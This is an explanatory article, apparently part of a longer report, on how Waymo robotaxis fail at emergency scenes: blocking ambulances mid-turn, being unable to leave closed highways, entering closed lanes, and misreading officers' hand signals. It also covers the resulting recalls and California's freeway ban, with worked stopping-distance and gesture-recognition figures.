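If the way ahead is closed for a long time, the car has to turn round. In a three-point turn, it drives forward with the wheels turned hard until it nears the far kerb, reverses with the wheels turned the other way, and then drives off in the new direction. The car is sideways across the road for most of the turn.

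A robotaxi is nearly five metres long and about two wide. Where parked cars leave seven metres of road between them, a robotaxi in its own lane leaves about five metres free, enough for an ambulance. If it is sideways, it leaves about two metres, split between its two ends, and nothing larger than a motorcycle can pass. Stopping, the usual response to a siren, therefore blocks the road when the car is halfway through a turn. The car should instead finish the turn, back into its old lane or pull into any opening nearby. All three require it to keep moving close to an approaching ambulance, which its designers have good reason to prevent in every other situation.

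Something very similar happened in Austin on 1 March 2026, after the mass shooting outside a bar on West Sixth Street. According to The Austin Chronicle, EMS Commander Roger Patterson told the April hearing that the first emergency call came at 1:58 am, and that about eight minutes later a Waymo stopped in the middle of Nueces Street in front of an ambulance. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that the car was on its way to pick up a passenger when it "identified a road blockage and began executing a U-turn." The company said an ambulance appeared during the turn, and the car "briefly yielded and was assisted by a nearby officer."

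A bystander's video shows what yielding amounted to. The car stood sideways and inched forward without clearing the way, according to CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* gives the timings, all approximate:

| Time in the video | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | A police officer arrives and scans a code on the car to reach Waymo |
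| 1 minute | He gets into the car |
| Just under 2 minutes | Having switched off the automated driving, he drives into a parking garage |

Waymo told Axios that the whole episode lasted under three minutes. According to Texas Public Radio's *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (2026), police told the city council that moving the car took a few minutes. The accounts roughly agree on the time but differ over why the car was turning. Waymo said the car immediately began a U-turn to clear the way, CBS News reports, which would make the turn a response to the ambulance. In the statement to FOX 7, the car began turning before it responded to the ambulance. That version fits the video better, and it means the car was already across the road when it had to decide how to yield.

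The ambulance found another route. Robert Luckritz, the head of the county's emergency medical service, said he didn't believe the blockage had affected any patient, noting that crews had reached the scene within 57 seconds and that more than 20 units had responded. He is probably right, but the 57-second figure is for the first crews to arrive, and the Waymo blocked an ambulance that came several minutes later. The time that ambulance lost on its detour is not public.

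The video also didn't show a second blockage. Holmes told the hearing that four or five Waymos had lined up at Sixth and Guadalupe, with ambulances stuck behind them. Responders tried for several minutes to wave the cars forward, but the cars moved only after someone contacted Waymo's remote staff. This blockage may have delayed more ambulances than the one in the video, although the cars there needed to drive forward rather than reverse.

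Philip Koopman, the safety engineer cited earlier with Widen, told Axios that people have an "amazing ability to muddle through" new and uncertain situations, where machine learning is at its worst. That fits the Austin video, but part of the problem is more specific and easier to fix. Before starting a turn near an emergency, the software could check whether it has time and room to finish, and have a way out ready for each stage. On a street full of arriving ambulances, that check would often rule out turning, and the car would then back up in its own lane or wait at the kerb.

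Cars can also get stuck halfway through a turn when no emergency vehicle is near. An Atlanta passenger, Lou Pizzichillo, filmed his Waymo stopping sideways during a three-point turn at a parking lot exit, where chains hung from a height barrier. A remote representative told him that the car was "not taking my suggestion". Attack of the Fanboy, which reported the incident in *Waymo car gets stuck while trying to leave a parking lot*, could not verify Waymo's side, so the story rests on one passenger's posts. If it is accurate, the software did not follow the representative's suggestion, and remote assistants can only help by making suggestions.

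### Backing out of a police scene in Phoenix

FOX 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix* reports that an empty Waymo drove through police tape and got stuck in an intersection on 20 November 2026, at the scene of a crash that had seriously injured two people. An officer walked up and called Waymo's support staff, who remotely guided the car as it backed out.

Waymo gave the station an account more favorable to the car. It said the car had already stopped, waiting to turn right, when an officer strung tape from a traffic pole to the bumper of a patrol vehicle. The tape came loose and fell to the road in front of the car, and the car inched forward. An officer stepped in front of it and signalled it to stop, which it did. After the officer contacted support, the car backed up and left by a different route.

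The two versions differ on whether the car broke through a barrier and which avenue it was on, but in both it left after an officer spoke to a remote employee. Neither gives a duration to compare with the five to ten minutes that Cruise's staff needed to back cars up in 2023. It is also unclear how much the employee contributed. According to Axios, Waymo's remote staff assist its cars but do not drive them, so "remotely guided" probably means that a person proposed or approved the reverse and the software carried it out.

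### What Waymo has said about reversing

Waymo wrote in its August 2023 post that when emergency vehicles block the road, responders find it more reassuring if a car begins a multi-point turn by reversing than by driving forward. This is probably because a car that starts forward heads towards the crew, who can't yet know that it will turn. Reversing first moves the car away from them, so if something then interrupts the turn, the car is farther from the scene.

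This finding is sensible, but the post does not say how far a car will back up, what makes it reverse or whether responders can request this, as San Francisco's crews had been trying to do that spring and summer.

After the Austin shooting, Waymo told The Austin Chronicle that it had given officials a confidential overview of the event, including planned improvements to its emergency response "procedures and capabilities". Waymo sent nobody to the April hearing, so outsiders can't check whether the improvements include finishing a turn when an ambulance appears, or only a faster way for police to get in and drive. *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) reports that a deputy constable had to get in and drive a Waymo after a gas explosion in Dallas. According to Texas Public Radio, Austin council member Zo Qadri said that his concerns applied to every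 operator in the city and that his office had contacted the others.

### Trucks with trailers

An articulated truck, a tractor pulling a trailer, is much harder to reverse than a car. When the tractor drives forward, it pulls the trailer into line behind it. When it reverses, it pushes the trailer, and any small angle between the two grows. If the tractor itself backs up in a straight line, the angle grows at this rate:

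(reversing speed ÷ trailer length) × sine of the angle

The length here is the distance from the hitch to the trailer's wheels, typically about 12 metres on a long trailer. If such a trailer started three degrees out of line, it would be about 4.5 degrees out after reversing five metres, which hardly matters. After 30 metres without correction, it would be about 35 degrees out and would soon fold against the tractor.

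Drivers correct a trailer's swing in reverse by steering the opposite way from how they would in a car, a little at a time. Software can do the same if it accurately measures the angle between the truck and the trailer. Beyond a certain angle, no steering will straighten them in reverse. The truck has to pull forward first, and at a fire that means moving into the space the fire engine needs.

The trailer also hides whatever is behind it from sensors on the tractor. A trucking company can put sensors on trailers too, but tractors swap trailers constantly, so it would have to equip every trailer or have someone stand behind and watch. The tractor and trailer together are around 20 metres long, which is too long for a three-point turn on most streets. California does not require heavy driverless trucks to have the override that lets responders take control, so a firefighter may be unable to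 drive one out of the way. It is therefore more important for a driverless truck than for a car to stop well short of a blocked scene, while there is still a side road or exit ahead of it.

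## Why is driving the wrong way off a closed highway harder still?

Backing up for a fire truck takes a few metres, but leaving a closed highway the wrong way can mean driving two or three kilometres against the direction of the lanes. Human drivers do this by trusting the officer and following the car in front, but a Waymo in California failed to drive out this way in August 2025.

### The grass fire on Interstate 280

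When a fire burned beside Interstate 280 near Redwood City, south of San Francisco, highway patrol officers sent the drivers who had reached it back the way they had come. One of the cars was a Waymo carrying a passenger. A Waymo remote assistance worker called 911 and told the dispatcher that the patrol had turned everyone around, "but unfortunately our car is not able to turn around". The worker wanted officers to drive the car away and find the passenger other transport. TechCrunch obtained the call through a public records request and quotes it in *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis*.

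An officer then spent about 30 minutes moving the car to a park-and-ride lot, according to Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site that summarises TechCrunch's findings. Machine Herald says the patrol directed traffic "to reverse on the freeway", which could mean that drivers backed up. The 911 call makes it more likely that they turned round and drove forwards. Either way, they were travelling against the normal direction of traffic.

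The worker did not explain why the car could not turn. The software may have had no such manoeuvre for a highway, the company may not have allowed its staff to approve one, or there may have been too little room among the other cars. Waymo would need a different remedy for each. The company's fallback was an officer, who was then unavailable for half an hour during a fire. At that pace, one officer would have needed two and a half hours to deal with five robotaxis in the same queue.

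TechCrunch says the incident "could be viewed as an edge case". That label is easier to defend here than for emergency scenes in general, where NHTSA rejected it, because police turn traffic round on a highway far less often than they block a street for a fire. But a robotaxi is now more likely to be on the highway when they do. Police1's *Waymo expands routes to include highways in some cities* (2025) reports that Waymo opened freeway trips to the public around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix only on 12 November 2025. The passenger at the fire was therefore probably an employee or an invited tester. A year later the company was also selling freeway rides in Miami and Austin.

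### Why the map rules out a wrong-way route

Route-planning software searches the map only in the lanes' direction of travel, typically by following links from one short segment of lane to the next. On a divided highway, every link points forward, so the only ways off it can find are the exits ahead.

If there is a fire between the car and the next exit, and the company marks the burning stretch as closed, the search finds no route. The car is then stuck even though the software has worked as its designers intended.

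The software that plans the next few seconds of driving is a second barrier. It normally forbids entering a lane against its direction, or heavily penalizes any path that does so. City driving already requires some exceptions, such as crossing the centre line to get round a parked delivery van. But that takes a few seconds, the car can check the whole stretch of oncoming lane it will use, and it can return to its own lane afterwards. None of this is true when the car has to drive two kilometres back to the last highway exit.

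Signs add another difficulty because most face away from a driver going the wrong way, except the "Wrong Way" signs at the ramps. Software that reads those signs should normally treat them as a reason to stop, so an exception for police orders has to override both the signs and the lane direction in the map.

Engineers could build such an exception without much trouble, for example by letting the company temporarily reverse the direction of travel on a chosen stretch of road in the car's map. Knowing when to use it is harder. If someone reverses the wrong stretch, or the right one ten minutes before it is empty, the car will drive into oncoming traffic while its planning software treats the route as normal.

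Turning round is easier on a highway than on a city street if the road is empty. Four lanes of 3.6 metres and two shoulders of 3 metres make a carriageway about 20 metres wide, and a typical car can turn round in about 12. A car in a stationary queue doesn't have that much room. As with reversing, the queue has to clear from the back, and a robotaxi in the middle has to move promptly once the cars behind it have gone, because the drivers ahead are waiting for it.

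Getting off the highway is also awkward. An exit ramp branches off at a shallow angle for forward traffic, so a car driving the wrong way has to pass the point where the ramp splits off and then make nearly a U-turn to enter it, after which it is going the right way. An entrance ramp is easier to steer into, but the car then drives the wrong way along it, towards a street from which other drivers may be turning in.

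### What has to be true before the car sets off

The wrong-way trip is safe only if officers have blocked the highway upstream and every entrance ramp between the block and the fire. Vehicles that passed before the block was in place must also have cleared the road. At 30 metres per second, about 67 miles per hour, a car takes 100 seconds to cover three kilometres, and a slow truck takes longer. A patrol car can follow the last of these vehicles through to confirm that nothing is behind it. The block must stay in place until the last car driving the wrong way has left the highway.

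A highway closed to the public may still carry fire engines and ambulances. They drive fast in the normal direction to reach the fire, straight towards the cars that police have turned round. Officers have to hold the emergency vehicles back or keep the two streams of traffic on opposite sides of the road.

A robotaxi can confirm very little of this by itself. If its sensors detect vehicles 300 metres away, it can check a tenth of a three-kilometre stretch, and less on a bend or over a hill. Forty cars turning round in an orderly way suggest that somebody told them to, but drivers near a wildfire may also turn round because they are frightened or copying the car in front. The robotaxi needs confirmation from someone who controls the closure, or from someone in contact with that person.

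Even an officer standing beside the car may not know that a ramp in the middle is still open when she has heard over the radio that the road is closed upstream. Human drivers who obey her run the same risk, but they would probably notice oncoming headlights and pull onto the shoulder. A robotaxi driving the wrong way needs an equivalent response, so it must keep looking for oncoming traffic even after someone has told it that there is none.

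### Meeting a car head-on

Much depends on the closure. In another example with illustrative figures, a robotaxi drives the wrong way at 10 metres per second, about 22 miles per hour, and a car that has slipped past the block comes toward it at 30 metres per second. They approach each other at 40 metres per second, so if they come into view 200 metres apart, they have five seconds to avoid a collision.

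Suppose both can brake at 6 metres per second every second, firm braking on a dry road. The robotaxi reacts in 0.5 seconds and the human driver in 1.5. The stopping-distance formula used earlier for reversing gives:

Robotaxi: 10 × 0.5 + 10² ÷ 12 = 13 metres

Oncoming car: 30 × 1.5 + 30² ÷ 12 = 120 metres

Together they need about 133 metres. With 200 metres of clear view, both stop with 67 metres to spare.

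On a bend with only 100 metres of visibility, the two cars collide. The robotaxi stops after 13 metres, which leaves the other car 87 metres to stop. It travels 45 of those before its driver brakes, and it is still doing 20 metres per second, or 45 miles per hour, when it hits the stationary robotaxi. Even if the robotaxi had been parked on the bend all along, the other car would have hit it at about 15 metres per second.

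Driving more slowly hardly helps, because the oncoming car accounts for nine-tenths of the distance. Slowing down also keeps the robotaxi on the road for longer. The table assumes that the last exit is two kilometres back and that one car an hour, on average, gets past the block at a random moment.

| Robotaxi's speed | Clear view needed | Time to reach the exit | Chance of meeting a car |
|---|---|---|---|
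| 5 m/s | 125 m | 6 min 40 s | 12% |
| 10 m/s | 133 m | 3 min 20 s | 7% |
| 15 m/s | 146 m | 2 min 13 s | 5% |
| 20 m/s | 163 m | 1 min 40 s | 5% |

The chance of meeting a car is higher than the length of the trip alone would suggest, because a car that entered the stretch up to 67 seconds before the robotaxi set off will still be on it. Most meetings would not end in a crash, since both vehicles can usually stop or steer clear. But even when the block lets only one car an hour through, the chance of a meeting is 7 per cent, which is far too high for a company to accept as routine.

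The 1.5-second reaction time is also optimistic for a human driver. Few people expect oncoming headlights in their own carriageway, and at night it takes time to realise that the lights are not on the other side of the median. If the driver needs 2.5 seconds to react, the clear view needed at 10 metres per second rises from 133 to 163 metres.

### Driving into closed lanes

A car told to drive the wrong way on a closed highway must not mistake an open road for a closed one. In 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly made the opposite mistake, driving into lanes that road crews had closed.

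| Date in 2026 | Place | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | One drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone |
| 19 April | Phoenix | Five did the same |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | Seven drove between cones into lanes under construction |
| 5 November | US 101 near Burlingame, California | Three entered an active construction closure |
| 6 November | Interstate 280, San Francisco | One tried to pass police cars holding back traffic |

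Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles after the 13 incidents of April and May. It owns all its cars, so the recall mainly meant a software update. Waymo's filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), gives two possible causes. The software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or it may have been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards".

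The second cause is how the planner weighs one danger against another when it scores paths. Here the weights may have made a coned-off lane score better than staying near some other hazard, in which case the car could have detected the cones correctly and still driven between them. A company that let its software drive the wrong way would have to weigh a fire against a possible head-on collision in the same manner.

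Elliot Slade, a passenger, said he and his fiancée were riding from San Mateo to San Francisco in May when their car reached a merge with construction signs and lights, and "it sped up". Police chased the car until it left the highway for a residential neighbourhood, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo offered Slade three free rides. His car may have been one of the seven from 18 May, but CBS News does not give the date of his trip.

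Twelve of the 13 incidents happened on two days, as one would expect when cars running the same software meet the same layout of cones. If one robotaxi wrongly started driving against traffic on a highway, the robotaxis behind it would probably do the same.

After the Phoenix events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars responded to closures. It restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, began updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving from 25 June. The update was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car when it detected it might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered a construction zone.

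Waymo filed another recall, 26E086, on 19 November. It covered eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). The recall affected all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles, as Rivers (2026) also reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The June recall had covered only cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system, but this one also included the sixth generation. A separate recall filed the same day concerned officers' hand signals at intersections.

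It is unclear how the 11 incidents match those that California's DMV described. The DMV says three cars entered closed lanes near Burlingame on 5 November, while AutoSpies' account of the filing lists three incidents on 9 November. One of the dates may be wrong, or three more cars may have entered closed lanes four days later. The DMV also described the Burlingame entries as one incident, but Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* places them on separate occasions.

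The counts also don't show whether the June update helped, though it clearly did not solve the problem. There were 13 incidents in about five weeks of spring and 11 in about six weeks of autumn, but the fleet had grown by autumn, the November recall covered closed lanes in general, and neither account gives Waymo's freeway mileage for the two periods.

Police officials in Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco told the Police Executive Research Forum (PERF) that driverless cars also struggle with irregular closures of ordinary streets during emergencies and major events.

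### The traffic break of 6 November

In a traffic break, patrol cars weave across the lanes to slow or hold all the traffic behind them, usually so that someone can clear the road ahead. On Friday 6 November 2026, a driverless Waymo tried to get past highway patrol officers who were running a traffic break on northbound Interstate 280 near John Daly Boulevard while debris was being removed.

People in another vehicle in the first row of traffic filmed it. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes how the Waymo edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated, and an officer swerved into the gap. AutoSpies adds that the car briefly used the shoulder. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that the highway patrol confirmed that several officers had blocked the car with their vehicles and that it then stayed back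 with the other traffic. The patrol had not been in contact with Waymo about the incident, and it was unclear whether anyone was inside the car.

Waymo had not explained the car's behaviour when these accounts appeared, but ordinary driving logic could produce it. The car had a few slow vehicles ahead, a gap beside them and an empty road beyond, and in normal traffic it should overtake. A traffic break has no cones, barriers or closure signs, so a driver has to infer the order from how the patrol cars move. WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) quotes Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, who told a local television station that an automated vehicle can identify everything on the road but "many times, it can't understand context". He also said that, according to the data, such vehicles are safer than human drivers.

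At both the traffic break and the grass fire, patrol cars stood on a freeway near an empty carriageway. Drivers had to keep out of it at the traffic break because somebody was working on the road ahead, but at the fire they could use it to drive in the wrong direction. Software that relies only on an empty road and flashing lights cannot distinguish these situations.

### California's ban and the national pause

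On 11 November the California DMV changed Waymo's permit to bar its driverless cars from the state's freeways, for both testing and passenger trips. The department said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working. It also cited the traffic break. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* notes that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrections that followed the May incidents.

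Waymo also stopped its commercial freeway rides outside California on the same day, although the DMV has no authority there. The suspension covered Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well as the Bay Area and Los Angeles. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the company continued testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel and did not say how long the suspension would last. Neither measure became public until 17 November.

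Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". That is hard to accept after two recalls in six months for the same kind of mistake. Waymo also noted that nobody was hurt in the Burlingame closure. But a construction zone has people on foot a few metres from the lane, and a run of harmless entries is little evidence that the next one will be harmless.

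On 20 November Waymo was still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Around the end of the month AutoSpies reported that Waymo would make no highway trips until it was confident that its cars could handle closed lanes. In California, Waymo must also show the DMV that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The department will then decide whether they may return.

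Waymo will face pressure to return to freeways soon. Koopman told The New York Times that freeways matter because robotaxis need them to reach airports, "a huge fraction of the value they can unlock". He welcomed the ban as firmer than earlier responses. The DMV's conditions, as reported, do not require cars to be able to drive the wrong way off a closed highway, so Waymo could meet all of them with cars that would still be stranded by another grass fire.

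### From missed closures to wrong-way driving

One could object that the two kinds of mistake have little to do with each other. Waymo's cars treated closed lanes as open, while a car that wrongly drives against traffic treats an open road as closed. Neither recall involved an incident of the second kind. A system that tends to miss closures might even be less likely to detect one that isn't there.

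Fixing the first mistake can make the second more likely. To stop cars entering construction zones, engineers make the software quicker to conclude that a road is closed. Waymo's June update slowed the car when it detected that it "may be" in a construction zone, which is sensible because a false alarm delays the car by only a few seconds. If the same conclusion also allowed the car to turn round and drive against the lanes, a false alarm could kill people. The software would need far stronger evidence before turning round than before slowing down, and nothing in the record of 2026 suggests that it could gather that evidence by itself.

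Recognising a wrong-way route is also the harder of the two tasks. Road crews put cones and ramp signs beside the road for drivers to see, and cameras and lidar can detect them, but Waymo's cars still drove past them. The evidence that a whole carriageway is free of oncoming traffic is mostly kilometres away, at a barrier or ramp that the car passed earlier or never passed.

A driverless car might still be able to make the trip. An officer could confirm the closure to the company, and a patrol car could lead the robotaxi back at low speed, so that any driver who had got past the closure would meet flashing lights first. The robotaxi would then have to follow the patrol car and watch for other vehicles, which is much closer to what it already does than working out for itself that the road is empty. But it would have to be certain that the vehicle in front was a patrol car and that its driver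 wanted to be followed.

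## How does the car know that an order is real and still in force?

On 8 May 2026 a Waymo stopped at an intersection because an officer had signalled it to. It then lost sight of the officer, moved off and hit another vehicle. To follow an officer's directions, the software must recognise a hand signal and establish whether the person has authority, whether the signal is for this car, what it means and when it stops applying. Human drivers can usually do this in a second or two, and they can wind down the window and ask if they are unsure.

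### Five things to establish

| What the software has to establish | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Is a person signalling? | A pedestrian adjusting a jacket looks like someone waving |
| Does that person have authority? | A raincoat covers the officer's uniform |
| Is the signal for this car? | The officer is waving on the next lane |
| What does it ask for? | "Back up" looks like "stop" |
| Is it still in force? | A passing bus hides the officer |

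If the software were right 95 per cent of the time on each question, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all five right only 77 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent each, it would get all five right 95 per cent of the time. Real mistakes tend to happen together, because darkness or heavy rain makes several of the questions harder at once. This slightly raises the chance of getting all five right overall, but concentrates the failures in the worst conditions.

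*Understanding Pedestrian Gesture Misrecognition* (2025) notes that pedestrians may adjust their clothing or raise a hand for reasons unrelated to traffic. Suppose a robotaxi passes 500 such people in a day and one officer giving a real order. If the software mistakes 1 per cent of the 500 gestures for orders, it will register five false orders for every real one. Across Waymo's 4,488 cars, that would be more than 22,000 false orders a day. The software could avoid many of them by ignoring gestures that last less than two seconds, but the car would then respond more slowly to the real officer.

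Police can also give orders without gesturing, as they did in the traffic break of 6 November. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan writes that his first traffic break confused him too, but he saw the lights and the swerving and stayed behind. A human driver would also stay out of an armed police standoff without a hand signal, but Police1 mentions a Waymo that drove through one in Los Angeles in December 2025 while officers held a suspect at gunpoint.

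States differ on whose signals a car must obey, and the software has to tell police officers, firefighters and flaggers apart mainly by their clothing, often at night and from some distance. Even two police officers can look quite different, such as a motorcycle officer in a helmet and a patrol officer in shirtsleeves.

Authority also matters more for some orders than for others. A car should stop for almost anyone who waves it down frantically, because stopping usually does little harm and the person may be warning it of a hazard, but it should not drive through a red light for just anyone.

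It can be hard to tell which car a signal is for. An officer in the middle of an intersection may hold back one lane with a raised palm while waving on the lane beside it. If the cars are 30 metres from her and their lanes are 3.6 metres apart, the directions from her to the two cars differ by only about 7 degrees. To work out which lane she is pointing at, the software has to measure the direction of her arm to within about 3.5 degrees, which is a shift of roughly 4 centimetres at the hand of an outstretched arm.

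Eye contact also helps human drivers understand an officer's signals. If the wrong driver starts to move, the officer notices and signals again. She can't make eye contact with a driverless car, but the car could use a light or loudspeaker to announce what it is about to do and give her time to correct it.

### "Stop", "go round" and "back up"

"Stop" is the easiest of the three orders to recognise because a single camera image can show the officer facing the car and holding up a palm.

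To signal "go round", an officer usually sweeps an arm towards a gap. The software has to track the movement across several images and then work out which gap the officer means. The same sweep could direct a car into the opposite lane, over a kerb or down a side street, depending on what is open.

No hand signal for "back up" is as well known as the raised palm for "stop". People often push both palms towards the car several times, which looks much like "stop" or "stay there". If the car mistakes "back up" for "stop", it goes on blocking the fire engine, but the opposite mistake is much worse because the car starts reversing towards whoever is behind it. The software should therefore require a longer and clearer signal to reverse than to stop.

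An officer can't convey "drive back to the last exit" with a single gesture. The driver has to turn round, wait for the cars behind to go first, keep to one side, drive against the normal direction of traffic and leave at a particular exit. An officer who circles a finger and points back down the highway conveys only the turn and the direction. Human drivers can fill in the rest because they passed the exit a few minutes earlier and the other cars are already heading for it, or because the officer comes to the window and explains. A robotaxi could at most treat the gesture as a prompt to get the details from the officer, through the car's voice link, or from the highway patrol.

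A car may also understand an order but be unable to follow it. Hogan asks what happens if police send a robotaxi along a route that leads onto a highway where it isn't allowed. This became a practical problem in California in November 2026, when the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. An officer setting up a detour may not know about the ban, and someone at the company would have to decide what the car should do.

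### Research on recognising gestures

Researchers have mostly tested gesture recognition in easier conditions than a fire scene. *When Stopping Fails* (2026), a paper on how driverless cars could work with people at emergency scenes, notes that the tests are controlled and use only the limited set of gestures in a particular standard. Software trained on those gestures may reliably label the official stop signal but have no label for a firefighter's improvised "back up".

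Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in words, might cope better with improvisation because developers train them on far more varied material. *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (Bossen, 2025) tested several of them on pilot datasets of traffic gestures without giving them examples of the task. The datasets include written descriptions of each person's body position and gesture. The average similarity between the models' own descriptions and captions written by experts was below 0.59, where 1 is a perfect match.

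The models also had to classify the gestures. Bossen scored them with F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's labels that are right) and recall (the share of real examples that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The models scored between 0.14 and 0.39, against an expert baseline of 0.70. If a model's precision and recall for "stop" were both 0.39, it would miss 61 of every 100 real stop signals, and 61 of every 100 gestures it labelled "stop" would be something else. Bossen concluded that none of the models was accurate and robust enough to trust. The expert baseline is also well below 1, which suggests that some of these gestures are ambiguous even to specialists.

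There has been less research on why the models fail. *Understanding Pedestrian Gesture Misrecognition* examines real traffic scenes in which a vision-language model misread or was unsure of a gesture. *When Stopping Fails* adds that such models are still prone to error when conditions differ from those in their training data, as they would on a smoky street at night. It also finds that driverless systems act inconsistently when a person's authority is uncertain. Even with better recognition, the software would need a rule for what to do when it estimates only a 70 per cent chance that it has seen an officer.

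These scores don't measure Waymo's cars. Bossen tested general-purpose models from early 2025 or before, while a robotaxi company can train its own software on recordings from its fleet. Waymo has listed real-time response to hand signals among its features since 2024, and *When Stopping Fails* cites a review by the testing company TÜV SÜD as evidence that certain robotaxis can respond to traffic police. But a car that can respond to police might follow 90% of their signals or 99.9%, and the difference would be obvious within an hour at a busy intersection.

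### Austin's complaint about ignored officers

According to Texas Public Radio, Austin's responders told a city council committee on 29 April 2026 that driverless cars typically obeyed traffic signals but had several times disregarded an officer directing traffic. Police often direct traffic by hand because the signals have failed or are wrong for the situation, so a car that gives a green light priority over an officer will be wrong in those cases.

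The complaint is hard to assess further because "several" doesn't give a rate, and the cars could have belonged to Waymo, Tesla or Avride, which have all operated in Austin. The cars could have failed to detect the officer, misread the signal or followed the traffic lights instead, and each fault would need a different fix.

Waymo did not attend the hearing. In a statement quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo declines to meet with Austin leaders*, the company said it had already briefed all five council offices that had asked for the meeting and more than 15 city officials. Council member Zo Qadri said Waymo had given no verbal or written commitment to adopt the solutions city staff had outlined. The crash that led to a recall over hand signals happened nine days after the hearing.

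### The crash of 8 May 2026

AutoSpies gives the fullest account of what Waymo told NHTSA. Officers were directing traffic by hand at an intersection, and one of them waved the robotaxi to a stop. Cross traffic then briefly blocked the robotaxi's view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car rolled forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

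The obstruction may matter as much as the car losing track of the officer. An officer standing in the road can often see vehicles that a waiting driver can't, and that may be why this officer held the car back. The car relied on its own view of an apparently empty intersection and disregarded someone who may have had a better view.

Recall 26E087 covers Waymo's whole driverless fleet, as does the closed-lane recall that the company filed the same day, 19 November. Waymo began sending out a software update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, according to AutoSpies and The Straits Times. Rivers points out that Waymo had, by its own account, solved the problem before it filed the notice. The first cars received the update four months after the crash, and the last ones almost six months after it. AutoSpies says the filing became public partly because NHTSA and Waymo had been discussing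 how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control.

Waymo completed the update on the same day that one of its cars tried to pass the traffic break on Interstate 280. The update concerned orders at intersections, so the incident doesn't mean that the update failed. It does show that a company can fix how its cars respond to one kind of order while leaving them unable to follow another.

### What the car has to remember

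Driving software usually keeps its record of a person for a short while after the sensors lose sight of them. A 12-metre bus passing at 5 metres per second hides an officer for about 2.4 seconds. Software that keeps the record for only one second would delete it while the bus is still passing, and would lose the officer's order too if the order was stored only as part of that record. Such a design could produce this crash, though the accounts of the recall don't say that Waymo's software worked this way.

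A safer design stores the order separately from the person who gave it. Engineers often write such logic as a state machine, which is a list of the states a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. One for an officer's stop signal might look like this:

| State | What the car does | What changes the state |
|---|---|---|
| No order | Follows signs and signals | An officer signals it to stop: go to "held, officer in view" |
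| Held, officer in view | Stays stopped | The officer waves it on: go to "released". The sensors lose the officer: go to "held, officer hidden" |
| Held, officer hidden | Stays stopped, looks for the officer and contacts a remote employee after 20 seconds | The officer reappears: go to "held, officer in view". Another officer waves it on, or the employee confirms that the police have finished: go to "released" |
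| Released | Checks that the way is clear and moves off slowly | An officer signals it to stop: go to "held, officer in view". It clears the intersection: go to "no order" |

On 8 May the car in effect went from "held, officer hidden" to "released" although none of the permitted events had happened.

To run this logic, the software has to record when it received a stop order and which lane the order covered. It should also record where the officer stood and what they looked like, so that it can recognise the same person once the bus has passed.

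The table also deliberately omits an empty intersection, a green light and other cars moving off. These are good reasons to go in ordinary traffic, but they don't cancel an officer's order. The other cars may be in a lane that the officer has waved on. The order also shouldn't expire on its own, so after 20 seconds the car stays where it is and contacts an employee.

A car can also obey an order for too long. If the officer drives away while a truck is blocking the car's view, a car that moves only when waved on will wait indefinitely and become an obstacle. Human drivers can tell the officer has gone because nobody is standing in the road, the patrol car has left and traffic on every side is following the lights again. Software could look for the same signs and report them to the remote employee as evidence that the car can move.

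### Leaving too early for school buses

Getting a car to move again at the right moment is difficult even when the end of the order is clearly defined. A driver who has stopped for a school bus may go once the red lights stop flashing and the stop arm folds in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that sometimes stopped for a bus but set off before then. According to the filing, Waymo had designed its software to avoid getting in the way of buses, and this aim may have conflicted with the duty to wait.

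Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to fix the problem. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 of its cars to determine whether the update had failed, and The Straits Times reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said the fix was in place. It would therefore be unwise to assume the hand-signal update has worked until someone publishes evidence from the road.

Remote staff can also let a car go by mistake. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Texas was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) takes this account from the preliminary findings of the National Transportation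 Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

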